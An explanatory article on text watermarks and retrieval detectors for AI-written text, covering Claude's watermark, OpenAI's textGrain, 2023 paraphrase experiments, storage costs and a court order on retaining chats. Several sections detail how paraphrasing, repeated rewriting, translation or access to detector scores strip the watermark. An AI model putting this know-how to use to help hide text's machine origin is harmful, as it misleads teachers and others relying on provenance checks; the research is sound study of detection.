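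This distinction matters to the public argument over Claude's watermark. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thought it highly unlikely that a company could hide a detectable signal in word choices without affecting the meaning. His doubts are fair for a strong green-list watermark. Aaronson replied that, with pseudorandom choices, there was no original text for the watermark to spoil, only "a cloud of probabilities" from which the program would have drawn one text or another. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, gives the example of a short passage about the weather with seven places where either of two words would do. The passage has 128 equally good versions, and the key only determines which one appears.

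The guarantee is limited because a provider uses one key for a long time, and with a fixed key the same few preceding words always shift the odds of the next word in the same direction. A phrase that the model writes very often may therefore tend to continue the same way, although varied contexts hide this in ordinary prose.

The best evidence on quality comes from a test on live Gemini traffic. Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some users and an unwatermarked one to others, then compared their rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Over nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. Raters in a separate controlled study also saw no difference in quality when they compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side. The live test was large enough to reveal a small general decline, but it was less suited to finding damage to one unusual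 kind of writing, such as rhymed verse, because most people never press either button and an overall average would hide the problem. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no figures.

### Length, forced words and edits

The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of a text, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length. If 37.5% of tokens are green instead of the expected 25%, as in the 200-token example, the test gives these results:

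| Tokens | Green by chance | Green in the text | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 100 | 150 | 5.8 |
| 800 | 200 | 300 | 8.2 |

At the same rate of matches, four times as much text doubles the detection score, so a short passage may be entirely the model's work and still have a score that could be due to chance. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) includes a 55-word paragraph with eight places where a similar word could have fitted. In the illustration, seven of the eight words match the key in the watermarked version and four in the ordinary one. If each match were a coin toss, about one unwatermarked paragraph in 28 would have at least seven matches. With 64 such places, the odds against getting at least 56 matches by chance would be more than three billion to one.

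Detection therefore depends on the number of real choices, which theorists measure as entropy. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir strengthen Aaronson's scheme so that nobody without the key can tell that a watermark is there. Their detector works on any text that contains an unbroken stretch with enough entropy, and they show that entropy normally increases with length.

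Factual writing has less entropy, as in the example of Newton's *Principia*. Anthropic expects computer code to carry less of the watermark than most other writing, with the pattern mainly in places such as comments, where the wording is arbitrary. But Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, because a programmer can choose the names of variables, the spacing and the order of terms in a sum. Both could be right, since a program with few choices per line can still have thousands of lines.

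Proofreading leaves the least room for a watermark, because the next word is close to certain while Claude is copying a person's sentence. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so Anthropic expects translated text to carry a watermark even though the ideas are someone else's.

Editing weakens a watermark more than the number of changed words suggests. Replacing a token removes its own evidence and also that of the tokens just after it, because the detector computes their keyed numbers from the wrong preceding tokens. In a scheme that looks back four tokens, one replacement affects five positions. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, only $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the positions keep their evidence, and the text would have to be nearly 18 times as long to reach the original score. A one-token context would preserve 56% of the positions. But with a longer context, the pattern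 repeats less often and is harder for an outsider to work out.

Raschka describes Claude's watermark as using a random seed computed from the secret key and the four previous words, whereas Anthropic says only "a few words".

### OpenAI's four years of hesitation

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner wrote and tested a working version of Aaronson's scheme at OpenAI. It could have gone into ChatGPT early on, but the company's leaders decided against using it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk he gave in late 2025, Aaronson says the leaders feared customers would hate the idea and move to a competitor without a watermark.

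OpenAI discussed the method publicly in 2024, when it updated a blog post on ways of tracing text. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* reports that OpenAI was considering classifiers, watermarks and metadata. BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reports that the watermark slightly changed how ChatGPT selected words, and that OpenAI was taking what it called a "deliberate approach". One concern was that people could easily get around the watermark, and another was its possible effect on people whose first language is not English, many of whom use ChatGPT to help them write.

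The commercial worry was that companies marking their text might lose customers to those that did not, so it was in nobody's interest to go first. A legal duty on every provider would remove the disadvantage. Aaronson had hoped that California would impose one, but the state's law covered only audio and visual content. Google went ahead voluntarily with Gemini in 2024. OpenAI announced its plan to mark text after the EU legislated. As late as June 2026, its statement supporting the EU's code listed marks for images but none for text. In August it told ChatGPT users that it planned to extend its marking to "all modalities including text", according to the Australian magazine Information Age, without giving a date or a method.

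### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, and according to Every, Anthropic has not published the exact settings. It changes how each token is picked after the model has computed the probabilities, so Anthropic did not need to train new models. InfoQ (2026) reports that the watermark added no tokens or delay and did not raise prices.

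The law that prompted the change applies in the EU, but Anthropic watermarks Claude's text everywhere. Anthropic says it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region and will keep looking at other approaches. The watermark also applies to Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

By early December the watermark covered older models too. Anthropic's list runs from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 back to Opus 3, released in 2024. For six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Lowering these settings makes the most likely words even more likely, so the watermark key has less influence on which words are chosen.

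Anthropic chose not to have the watermark identify users, although this was technically possible. Aaronson noted that a watermark could easily record which model wrote a text and perhaps a few more details, such as the date.

News coverage focused on how people would interpret a positive result. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office using Claude to tidy up or translate its own release might add an AI watermark to it. Anthropic expects light corrections to leave too little of the watermark to detect, but accepts that its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

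Anthropic has not published detection rates for edited or unedited text. Its statement that light editing will probably not remove the watermark is plausible, since by the arithmetic above, a four-token scheme keeps 77% of its evidence when someone replaces 5% of the words. But nobody outside the company can say how long a passage the deployed detector needs.

### textGrain in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It planned to start marking text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, over the following weeks for eligible EU users on all plans. Outside the EU, text from ChatGPT and Codex stays unmarked by default. Business customers using OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on for certain models in any country, but it is off by default. In November, Dao and colleagues described the Codex rollout as still under way.

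Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee set out the design on the basis of OpenAI's technical report. textGrain combines the lists of the green-list scheme with the unchanged odds of Aaronson's, and limits how much of each choice the key may control:

1. The key divides the vocabulary into groups of tokens.
2. The program sets up a table with a row for each group and a fixed number of columns. The key fills each cell with a random score.
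3. The program links columns to groups so that high-scoring cells come up more often. Each group must keep its original total probability when averaged over the columns.
4. The program selects a column at random, picks a group using the odds for that column, and then draws a token from the group using the model's own probabilities.

At step 3, a limit called the entropy budget applies. The link between columns and groups may use up at most a fraction $\beta$ of the uncertainty in the model's choice. Suppose that one group contains "overcast" and another contains "grey" and "windy", that each group has a total probability of 0.5, and that the table has two columns. Without a budget, one column could always lead to "overcast" and the other to the second group. With a $\beta$ of 0.19, the strongest link allowed would make "overcast" about 80% likely in one column and 20% likely in the other.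 The average is still 50%, and a user who asks the same question again can get a different answer. If $\beta$ is 0, there is no watermark.

The detector scores each token from its cell in the table and adds up the scores with Aaronson's formula. It counts each run of preceding words only once.

textGrain's extra variety comes with a weaker signal. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, with a fixed number of columns, which is OpenAI's default, textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max in long texts with little freedom of wording. When the model's uncertainty about each word halves, textGrain needs about four times as much text to be detectable, while Gumbel-max needs only about twice as much. The loss comes from the small number of columns, not from preserving variety, since they construct a different scheme that preserves as much variety and is easier to detect. They also prove that,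 with a fixed number of columns, OpenAI's simple way of adding up scores eventually detects the watermark in every case where any test could. But when a fixed share of a text keeps its watermark, the chance of missing it falls more slowly as the text gets longer than it would with the best possible test. They propose a detector that reaches the best rate.

These results are for very long texts, and they do not contradict OpenAI's own tests, in which textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods OpenAI tried, including SynthID. OpenAI did not publish figures for that comparison. The difference may be small on ordinary prose, where many word choices are possible. It should be larger on constrained text, and OpenAI did find "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. Its figures of 80% detection at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 are for psychology.

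Editing sharply reduces detection. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's published tests, the detection rate dropped to 17% once 25% of the words had changed, with the target false positive rate still at 1%. Translation and rewording also remove most of the signal. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, also identifies editing as the weak point. A drop of roughly this size would be expected if each keyed choice depends on three or four preceding tokens. Scattered changes to a quarter of the words would then destroy about 70% to 75% of the evidence, and a detection rate of 95% would fall to somewhere around 10%. A student would find it tedious to change one word in four by hand, but another language model could do it in a few seconds.

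### One key and a 1% target

A watermark can meet OpenAI's target of a 1% false positive rate on average across keys but miss it with the key in use. The mathematics of Gumbel-max, the green lists and textGrain guarantees that a given human text will rarely match a key chosen at random, but a provider draws one key and applies it to everybody's writing. Dao and colleagues give a simple example. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a provider that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag one human text in ten.

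They tested this with 1,000 keys for each scheme. OpenAI's textGrain detector is not public, so they built their own version from the technical report. Its average false positive rate stayed close to 1% on every type of text, but some keys had much higher rates. A bad key might, for example, happen to favour words or phrases that are common in one kind of writing.

A provider can guard against bad keys by requiring stronger evidence. Suppose it wants an overall false positive rate of at most 1%. It can accept a 0.5% chance of drawing a bad key and a 0.5% error rate for every other key. Dao and colleagues prove that the detector meets this target if it flags a text only when the chance of such a high score is below the product of the two, 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. The proof works because if the error rate averages at most 1 in 40,000 over all keys, no more than one key in 200 can have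 an error rate above 0.5%.

In the green-list test, this threshold is a $z$ of about 4.1, which the 200-token passage with 75 green tokens would only just reach. A test that allowed 1% false positives on average would need a $z$ of about 2.3. The stricter threshold misses more short and edited passages, though Dao and colleagues found the loss small for most watermarks. Their proof does not cover the Bayesian SynthID detector, because its threshold comes from sample texts rather than a formula.

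### Who can run the detectors

Checking a text also requires the provider's key, and no company has made its text detector public. Google was the first to restrict access. Outsiders have to apply to use its detector for Gemini's text, and Aaronson complains that the company has been "stingy" with approvals. Google has released code for SynthID-Text that other developers can use with their own models and keys, but they can't use it to check whether Gemini wrote something.

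Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, and Aaronson understood this to mean that anyone would be able to check a text. On 20 November, Andrew Stellman wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that most people still had no way to test for the mark. In early December the service was still in private preview, and organisations outside it could only register their interest. Anthropic plans to widen access but has not given a date.

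Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use OpenAI's detector, which reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and gives no information about the user or the conversation. Rijo quotes the company's reason for keeping it off the public web: "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI also plans to open-source textGrain's code, which would let outside researchers test the method thoroughly, though not with OpenAI's key.

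These restrictions exclude many of the people who most want to check a text. Aaronson's university colleagues have asked him for years how to tell whether students use AI to cheat, and for now he mostly sends them to Pangram, which judges text by its style. Even a teacher with access to every provider's detector would miss most ChatGPT essays from outside the EU, because they carry no watermark.

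## Tests of both methods on rewritten and mixed text

In 2023, three research teams tested both retrieval and a watermark on rewritten text. No study since then appears to have compared the two directly. The 2023 tests used models far weaker than today's and the green-list watermark, not the schemes now in Claude and ChatGPT. Most of the tests searched databases of a few thousand outputs or fewer. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products, but the reasons each method succeeded or failed should still apply.

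### Paraphrased answers to the same questions

Krishna and colleagues compared the methods on the answers to Reddit questions described earlier. They added the green-list watermark, with its default settings, to GPT2-XL and to OPT-13B, an open model from Meta. They could not test the watermark on GPT-3.5 because only OpenAI could change how that model picked its tokens. They rewrote the answers with DIPPER and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human-written answers. Retrieval searched 3,000 outputs from the model being tested. The table gives the share of the model-written answers, each about 300 tokens long, that each method caught.

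| Model | DIPPER settings | Watermark | Retrieval (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | no rewriting | 100% | 100% |
| GPT2-XL | vocabulary 60 | 71.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT2-XL | vocabulary 60, order 60 | 55.8% | 97.8% |
| OPT-13B | no rewriting | 100% | 100% |
| OPT-13B | vocabulary 60 | 65.5% | 99.3% |
| OPT-13B | vocabulary 60, order 60 | 51.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | no rewriting | no test | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | vocabulary 60 | no test | 98.6% |
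| GPT-3.5 | vocabulary 60, order 60 | no test | 96.2% |

The watermark worked well after lighter rewriting, detecting 98.9% of GPT2-XL's answers at a vocabulary setting of 20 and 90.7% at 40. Even after the heaviest rewriting, it detected more of them than the style-based detectors, OpenAI's classifier (32.7%) and DetectGPT (7.6%). For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's classifier was the best alternative to retrieval, and it detected 38.1% of the most heavily rewritten answers.

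Wikipedia articles were a harder test for retrieval. After the heaviest rewriting, the watermark caught 57.2% of GPT2-XL's continuations, and BM25 caught 98.0% when the database held only GPT2-XL's outputs. Adding the outputs of the other two models lowered BM25's rate to 78.7%. For OPT-13B, the same change lowered BM25's rate from 95.3% to 79.1%, while the watermark caught 52.8%. For GPT-3.5, BM25 caught 37.4% with either database.

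The unchanged figure for GPT-3.5 suggests that its outputs alone determined the threshold for the shared database. The memorised articles suggested earlier would explain this, because they would raise the threshold for every text, including paraphrases of GPT2-XL's outputs. GPT-3.5's outputs thus made GPT2-XL's text harder to trace. A provider that stores all its models' outputs together could have the same problem unless it sets a separate threshold for each model. A watermark test avoids this problem because its result does not depend on the provider's other outputs.

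### Which words survive a paraphrase

A green-list detector can use a token only if the token before it is also unchanged. In the earlier example about HMS New Zealand, the paraphrase keeps nine of the stored sentence's 13 words but only three of its 12 pairs of neighbouring words: "HMS New", "New Zealand" and "shrapnel and". If the watermark computed each choice from the four preceding words, none of its evidence would be left.

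The word pairs that survive paraphrasing are also the least useful for detecting a watermark. After "HMS New", the model was almost certain to write "Zealand", so the watermark key had hardly any influence on that word. Paraphrasers tend to keep names, dates and technical terms because these have no good synonyms. Such words carry little of the watermark, but BM25 gives them the most weight because they are rare.

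Word order explains another part of the gap. When DIPPER reordered the text as well as changing the vocabulary, watermark detection on GPT2-XL fell another 15 points and BM25 detection fell one. BM25 ignores word order, while moving or rewording a phrase breaks up the sequences a watermark relies on. If someone changes a quarter of an output's words, as in the OpenAI test where detection fell to 17%, its F1 score against the stored copy is still about 0.75.

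An embedding search may recognise a passage even after someone has replaced nearly every distinctive word. In either kind of search, though, detecting more heavily rewritten text requires a looser threshold, which produces more false positives.

Krishna and colleagues considered an objection to counting these results against the watermark. The words of a passage rewritten by DIPPER come from DIPPER, so a detector for GPT2-XL arguably should not find GPT2-XL's mark in it. They replied that a detector is of little practical use if one pass through a paraphraser defeats it. The objection does point to a difference in what a positive result means. A retrieval match is evidence that the content passed through the model, whatever the source of the final wording, while a watermark is evidence only about the wording. The origin of the content matters more to a teacher who suspects that a student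 handed in a reworded ChatGPT essay.

### How much meaning the paraphrases lost

Krishna and colleagues used P-SP, the embedding model from their retrieval tests, to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They counted a paraphrase as faithful if its similarity to the original was above 0.76, the average for two human translations of the same paragraph. After the heaviest rewriting, 96.2% of the paraphrases of GPT2-XL's answers were faithful by this measure, as were 92.9% for OPT-13B's answers, 98.3% for GPT-3.5's answers and 88.4% for GPT-3.5's Wikipedia continuations.

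The human raters described earlier were stricter, although DIPPER had not reordered any of the texts they saw. Their comments show that DIPPER sometimes left out content or changed invented names, such as "Homing Attack". An embedding score hardly changes when one name is wrong, but a reader who knows the subject would notice. Some of the rewrites that escaped watermark detection were therefore less accurate than the originals.

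### Longer texts and human rewriters

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues judged watermarks more favourably in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). The lead researchers had designed the green-list scheme, just as Krishna's team had designed the retrieval detector. Kirchenbauer's team agreed that rewriting weakens a watermark, but argued that a detector can still find it given enough text.

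In one test, a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters continued web texts, and DIPPER or GPT-3.5 then rewrote the results. Without rewriting, detection had an AUROC above 0.999. Rewriting lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for texts of 600 tokens, where it stayed above 0.9. These figures look better than those of Krishna and colleagues partly because the DIPPER settings were milder, at 40 for both vocabulary and order. AUROC also averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag a large share of human writing, so Krishna and colleagues recommend reporting detection at a low false positive rate.

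The benefit of length follows from the green-list test. Suppose that rewriting leaves the share of green tokens slightly above the share $\gamma$ expected by chance, at $\gamma(1+\varepsilon)$. The number of tokens needed to reach a score of $z$ is then

$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$ and a threshold of $z = 4$, this simplifies to $48/\varepsilon^2$. A text with 37.5% green tokens has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and needs 192 tokens. If rewriting brings the share down to 31.25%, the surplus is half as large and the detector needs 768 tokens. At 27.5% it needs 4,800 tokens, or about 3,600 words, which is longer than most student essays. A weak watermark is therefore detectable in principle, but the text someone wants to check is often too short.

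Kirchenbauer and colleagues reduced the damage that each edit does to a longer-context watermark. Their scheme looks at four tokens but uses only the one with the smallest keyed value, so if two of the four disappear, the detector still has an even chance of recovering the right value. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the text, this watermark was easier to detect than one that combined all four tokens. Code and legal text were still harder to detect than other text, even before rewriting.

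The team also paid 14 graduate students with writing experience to remove the watermark by hand while keeping the meaning and length, with a $100 gift certificate for each of the three best. The students removed it more effectively than either machine, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a threshold that would wrongly flag roughly one human text in 30,000. Two students changed so little that the detector needed only about 250 tokens. One strong paraphraser avoided detection but did not submit enough text for a firm conclusion.

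The test on students' rewrites is the best evidence that a watermark can survive human rewriting, but its design favoured the watermark. The 800 tokens came from several answers by the same person, so a teacher with one short essay would have less text to test. The watermark was also unusually strong, with a boost of $\delta = 4$ that multiplied the weight of each green token by about 55. The test included only answers whose watermark score was above 9 before rewriting. In a separate comparison at the same strength, readers preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 cases (62%), so a provider that wanted this much protection would probably have to accept worse writing. Nobody ran the students' rewrites through a retrieval detector, so the two methods cannot be compared on them.

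### Model text inside a longer document

People often paste a few paragraphs from a chatbot into something they wrote themselves. The model's words are unchanged, but they are only a small part of the text. Retrieval performed worse than the watermark on these mixed documents.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared retrieval and watermarking directly, using original texts of 1,000 tokens. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark after DIPPER or GPT-3.5 had rewritten the whole text. The watermark did better across false positive rates below 10% on documents in which 25% or 10% of the tokens came from the model, in one block or three.

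If a mixed document gets longer and its proportions stay the same, its watermark score rises but its similarity score does not, because the similarity score measures the proportion of text that matches. Suppose a quarter of a document comes from the model, half the tokens in that part are green, and a quarter of the rest are green by chance. Then 31.25% of all the tokens are green, which gives a $z$ of 3.5 at 600 tokens and 9.1 at 4,000. For retrieval, if a 1,000-word document contains 250 words of a 1,000-word stored output, and nothing else matches, the F1 score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. It is still 0.25 if all three lengths are multiplied by four. Common words such as "the" raise the score, but they also raise the scores of unrelated human documents.

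Watermark detection weakens when watermarked text is mixed with unwatermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report an AUROC below 0.7 for 200-token documents that were a quarter watermarked. For 600-token documents, they report a figure above 0.95 in their introduction but below 0.85 in their results section, so the size of the loss is uncertain. When only 10% of the text was watermarked, the ordinary test performed poorly, and they replaced it with WinMax, which applies the ordinary formula to every continuous stretch of the document and keeps the highest score.

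A 1,000-token document might contain one 100-token passage from the model, with half of the passage's tokens green and the rest of the document at the chance rate of a quarter. The whole document then has 275 green tokens against an expected 250, and $z$ is only 1.8. The passage alone has 50 against an expected 25, and $z$ is 5.8. But a document of this length has about half a million possible stretches, and some will score high by luck. The provider therefore needs a higher threshold, which it has to set by testing human-written text. On short documents, WinMax separated human from watermarked writing less well than the ordinary test did.

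The comparison probably understates the watermark's advantage. The team surrounded the watermarked text with human writing, but for retrieval they used a second answer by the same model to the same prompt as the surrounding text, because this was convenient for their software. That answer resembled the stored output more than human writing would have, and the team acknowledged that this setup was probably "overly generous" to retrieval.

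Krishna and colleagues ran a smaller test on fragments, with 2 million stored outputs. BM25 detected 86.2% of unedited halves of stored outputs. Such a fragment can have an F1 score of at most 0.67, because half the words in the stored output are missing from it. When the team joined halves of two different outputs, the detection rate was 94.7%, perhaps because either half could lead to its source. After DIPPER rewrote the fragments, the rates fell to 68.8% for single halves and 56.1% for joined text.

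A provider could improve these results by splitting both the stored outputs and the candidate into passages and searching for each passage separately. This is the retrieval equivalent of WinMax and has a similar drawback, since each extra comparison could produce a chance match. BM25 also did badly on short passages in the length test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues stored only complete outputs because they thought keeping fragments of every length would be unrealistic. Their results therefore apply to the 2023 design, and searching by passage might narrow the gap.

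### Repeated rewriting

In the tests described so far, a paraphraser rewrote each text only once. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, measured detection after up to five rewrites. They used news passages of about 300 tokens and stored 1,000 outputs from the small model OPT-1.3B for the retrieval test.

Retrieval still found almost all the passages after one rewrite by DIPPER, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five. The watermark weakened faster. Its detection rate on OPT-13B's text, at a 1% false positive rate, fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one rewrite and to below 20% after five. Ghosal and colleagues' figure of a 75% loss for retrieval, mentioned earlier, appears to come from a previous version of this experiment. If so, the size of the effect depends considerably on the set-up.

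Retrieval's advantage over watermarking fits the earlier explanation. If each rewrite kept a random three quarters of the words, five rewrites would leave 24% of the original words but only about 6% of the neighbouring pairs. Real paraphrasers keep names more often than other words, which helps retrieval further.

A watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged did no better. The team applied one such scheme, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, to Llama-2-13B and rewrote the output with a smaller Llama model. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one rewrite and to 26.4% after five. This scheme is closer to today's products than green-list watermarks are, because SynthID-Text and textGrain also aim to preserve the model's probabilities.

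Attackers evaded detection much more easily when they had access to a detector's scores. The watermark's detection rate on text from OPT-1.3B then fell to 4%, and the accuracy of retrieval fell to around 50%.

Krishna and colleagues had expected repeated rewriting to cause too much drift in meaning. Sadasivan's team disputed this on the basis of three checks:

- Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the content of 20 passages after each rewrite. Across all five rounds by DIPPER, they gave 70% of the ratings as 4 or 5 out of 5, where 4 allows for minor factual differences. In the fifth round alone the share was 61%. For Llama-2 the figures were 83% and 80%.
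- A language model answered questions about paraphrased passages almost as accurately as before, with 95.5% correct after five rewrites by DIPPER against 97% for the originals.
- Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 5.2 to 8.7 after five rewrites by DIPPER and to 10.5 with Llama-2. A higher figure usually means less fluent writing.

The question test is weak evidence, because each passage had only one question and a rewrite could pass after getting several other facts wrong. The ratings suggest a real loss, since nearly four in ten of those for DIPPER's fifth rewrites were 3 or lower, meaning that the text differed significantly from the original. Someone posting spam might not care, but a student would have to check the result and might lose much of the time saved. Better paraphrasers would reduce this problem, as Sadasivan and colleagues predicted.

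Some researchers now design watermark detectors to account for repeated rewriting. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) combines scores from short stretches of text with a measure of how well the watermark persists through successive paraphrases.

### Newer tests and watermarks based on meaning

Most recent work compares watermarks with each other, and often relies on old paraphrasers. *AliMark* (2026) reports much worse green-list results than those of 2023. Before rewriting, the detector caught all the watermarked 12-sentence texts by gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, at a 1% false positive rate. After rewriting by any of four tools, including DIPPER and GPT-3.5, it caught at most 0.2%. Krishna and colleagues had found over 50% with the same kind of watermark and DIPPER. A 100% detection rate before rewriting does not show how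 far the scores were above the threshold, and a short text by a model with predictable word choices may have had almost no margin. *PASA* (2026) confirms the effect of word order. As DIPPER's reordering setting rose from 0 to 80, with the vocabulary setting held at 60, the green-list scheme's scores fell by between 8% and 35%, depending on the measure.

SynthID fared better in *Vaporizer* (2026), where the most effective rewriting method removed the watermark in 14% of cases and translation was the least effective. But OpenAI found that translation removed most of textGrain's signal. Text that ends up in another language keeps almost none of its original tokens, so a token-based watermark detector has little evidence left. BM25 could match little except names and numbers. An embedding model trained on several languages might still recognise the passage, which would be a clear advantage for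 retrieval, but none of the three 2023 teams tested this.

Both methods have been tested on summaries only indirectly. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase long passages, it often condensed them instead, cutting texts of 1,000 tokens to about 300. A summary that short could have an F1 score of at most 0.46 against the stored original, even if every word came from the original. Retrieval still equalled or beat the watermark on these texts, which had lost most of the tokens that the watermark test could count.

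Other researchers have tried to make watermarks survive paraphrase by putting the pattern in the meaning of whole sentences. According to *SAMark* (2026), these semantic watermarks divide the space of possible sentence embeddings into valid and invalid regions, much as the green-list scheme divides the vocabulary. If the embedding of a drafted sentence falls in an invalid region, the model tries again. A paraphrase with nearly the same meaning usually stays in the same region, so the detector can still count it as valid.

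Like retrieval, this approach relies on meaning, but the provider does not have to store any text. Its drawback is that each sentence provides only one piece of evidence. If half the space is valid, an unwatermarked sentence has an even chance of passing. In a text of 12 sentences, at least 11 must then pass to keep false positives below 1%, so the detector misses the watermark if two sentences fail. If only a quarter of the space is valid, eight of the 12 are enough, but the model needs an average of four drafts per sentence instead of two. The watermark is also less likely to survive when a paraphraser rewrites a whole paragraph instead of one sentence at a time, because the paraphraser may merge or split sentences, and the detector then checks different sentences from the ones the model generated.

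*Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), the closest thing to a recent general comparison, tested six watermarks and two automatic detectors on text from six sizes of Qwen2.5, but did not include retrieval. No method did best in every scenario. The automatic detectors did better on short texts, and the watermarks held up better when rewriting changed individual words.

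### Using both methods together

Retrieval and watermarks fail for different reasons, so a provider could gain from using both. Krishna and colleagues suggested this in 2023. Their figures for the most heavily rewritten GPT2-XL answers give an idea of the possible gain, if one assumes that the two detectors make their errors independently:

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
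| Watermark alone | 55.8% | 1% |
| Retrieval alone | 97.8% | 1% |
| Flag if either finds a match | 99.0% | 2.0% |
| Flag only if both find a match | 54.6% | 0.01% |

Requiring both detectors to match would make false accusations about a hundred times rarer, but the provider would miss nearly half of the rewritten texts. Assuming that the detectors err independently is reasonable for human writing, because the number of green tokens in a person's text has no obvious link to how closely it resembles a stored output. The assumption is less safe for rewritten text, because a very heavy rewrite weakens both detectors. Accepting either match would then catch slightly fewer texts than the table suggests, and requiring both would catch slightly more. On mixed documents, where the watermark did better, accepting either match would probably help more.

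*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes WaterPool, a 2025 research design by Huang and Wan that combines retrieval and watermarking more closely. WaterPool stores an embedding of each output with a private key for that output. To check a text, the detector finds the closest stored embedding and runs the watermark test with its key. A person's essay that resembles a stored output should fail the watermark test, because the person did not use the key. But the test still depends on the words, so a rewrite heavy enough to erase the watermark would escape detection even if the search found the right entry. The provider would have to keep a record for every output, though it could store embeddings instead of the text.

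## What it costs to keep every output

The disk space for a retrieval detector is cheap. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes a month, assuming 2 billion visits, 500 tokens per visit and about 5 bytes per token. That estimate is now far too low. In July 2025, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 500 tokens per answer, that comes to 75 billion outputs and about 190 terabytes of plain text in a 30-day month. Today's volume is probably higher, since OpenAI now reports over a billion users a week in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

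The table shows how the size depends on what the provider keeps.

| Kept for each output | Size | One month of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2,500 bytes | 190 terabytes |
| Embedding of 768 numbers | 3,072 bytes | 230 terabytes |
| Cryptographic hash | 32 bytes | 2.4 terabytes |

Cloud companies charge roughly two cents a month to store a gigabyte, so storing the full text of one month's outputs would cost about $4,000 a month. A year's text would fill about 2,250 terabytes. For comparison, Krishna and colleagues put Google's search index at more than 100,000 terabytes.

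Searching the outputs costs more than storing them. At the speed of the 2023 test, 15 million outputs a second, one machine would take 83 minutes to search one month's 75 billion outputs. A thousand machines could do it in five seconds, but if teachers and editors submitted a million texts a day, the searches would need about 58,000 machines running around the clock. A provider would therefore need an index that skips nearly all the comparisons, as web search engines do, and it would sometimes miss the matching output. Testing for a watermark takes only the text and the key, so the amount of computation does not depend on how much the model has written.

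These are still modest sums for a company that runs a large language model. Storing the text creates larger problems, because courts can demand it, customers may object to its being kept, and outsiders may use the detector to learn something about it.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar suits. They allege, among other things, that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, which made users' conversations possible evidence. Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the cases in federal court in New York, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence.

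In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting conversations and asked Wang to make it keep all of them. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set apart or anonymise the chats that users had wanted deleted. Its lawyers replied that privacy laws around the world give people the right to have such data deleted. By May they had still not said whether the company would set the data apart voluntarily. In her *Order* of 13 May 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

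OpenAI's lawyers objected in a letter of 14 May 2025 that the company would have to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang declined to change her decision in a second *Order* two days later. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the duty to keep outputs covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use of the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with a zero data retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores.

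OpenAI then took the matter to Stein. In OpenAI's objection of 3 June 2025, its lawyers made three main arguments:

- The publishers had no evidence that people who get articles out of ChatGPT are more likely to delete their chats to cover their tracks, and had conceded that it is hard to get articles out of ChatGPT at all.
- OpenAI already held tens of billions of conversations that users had not deleted, and had been asking the publishers for months to propose a way of sampling them.
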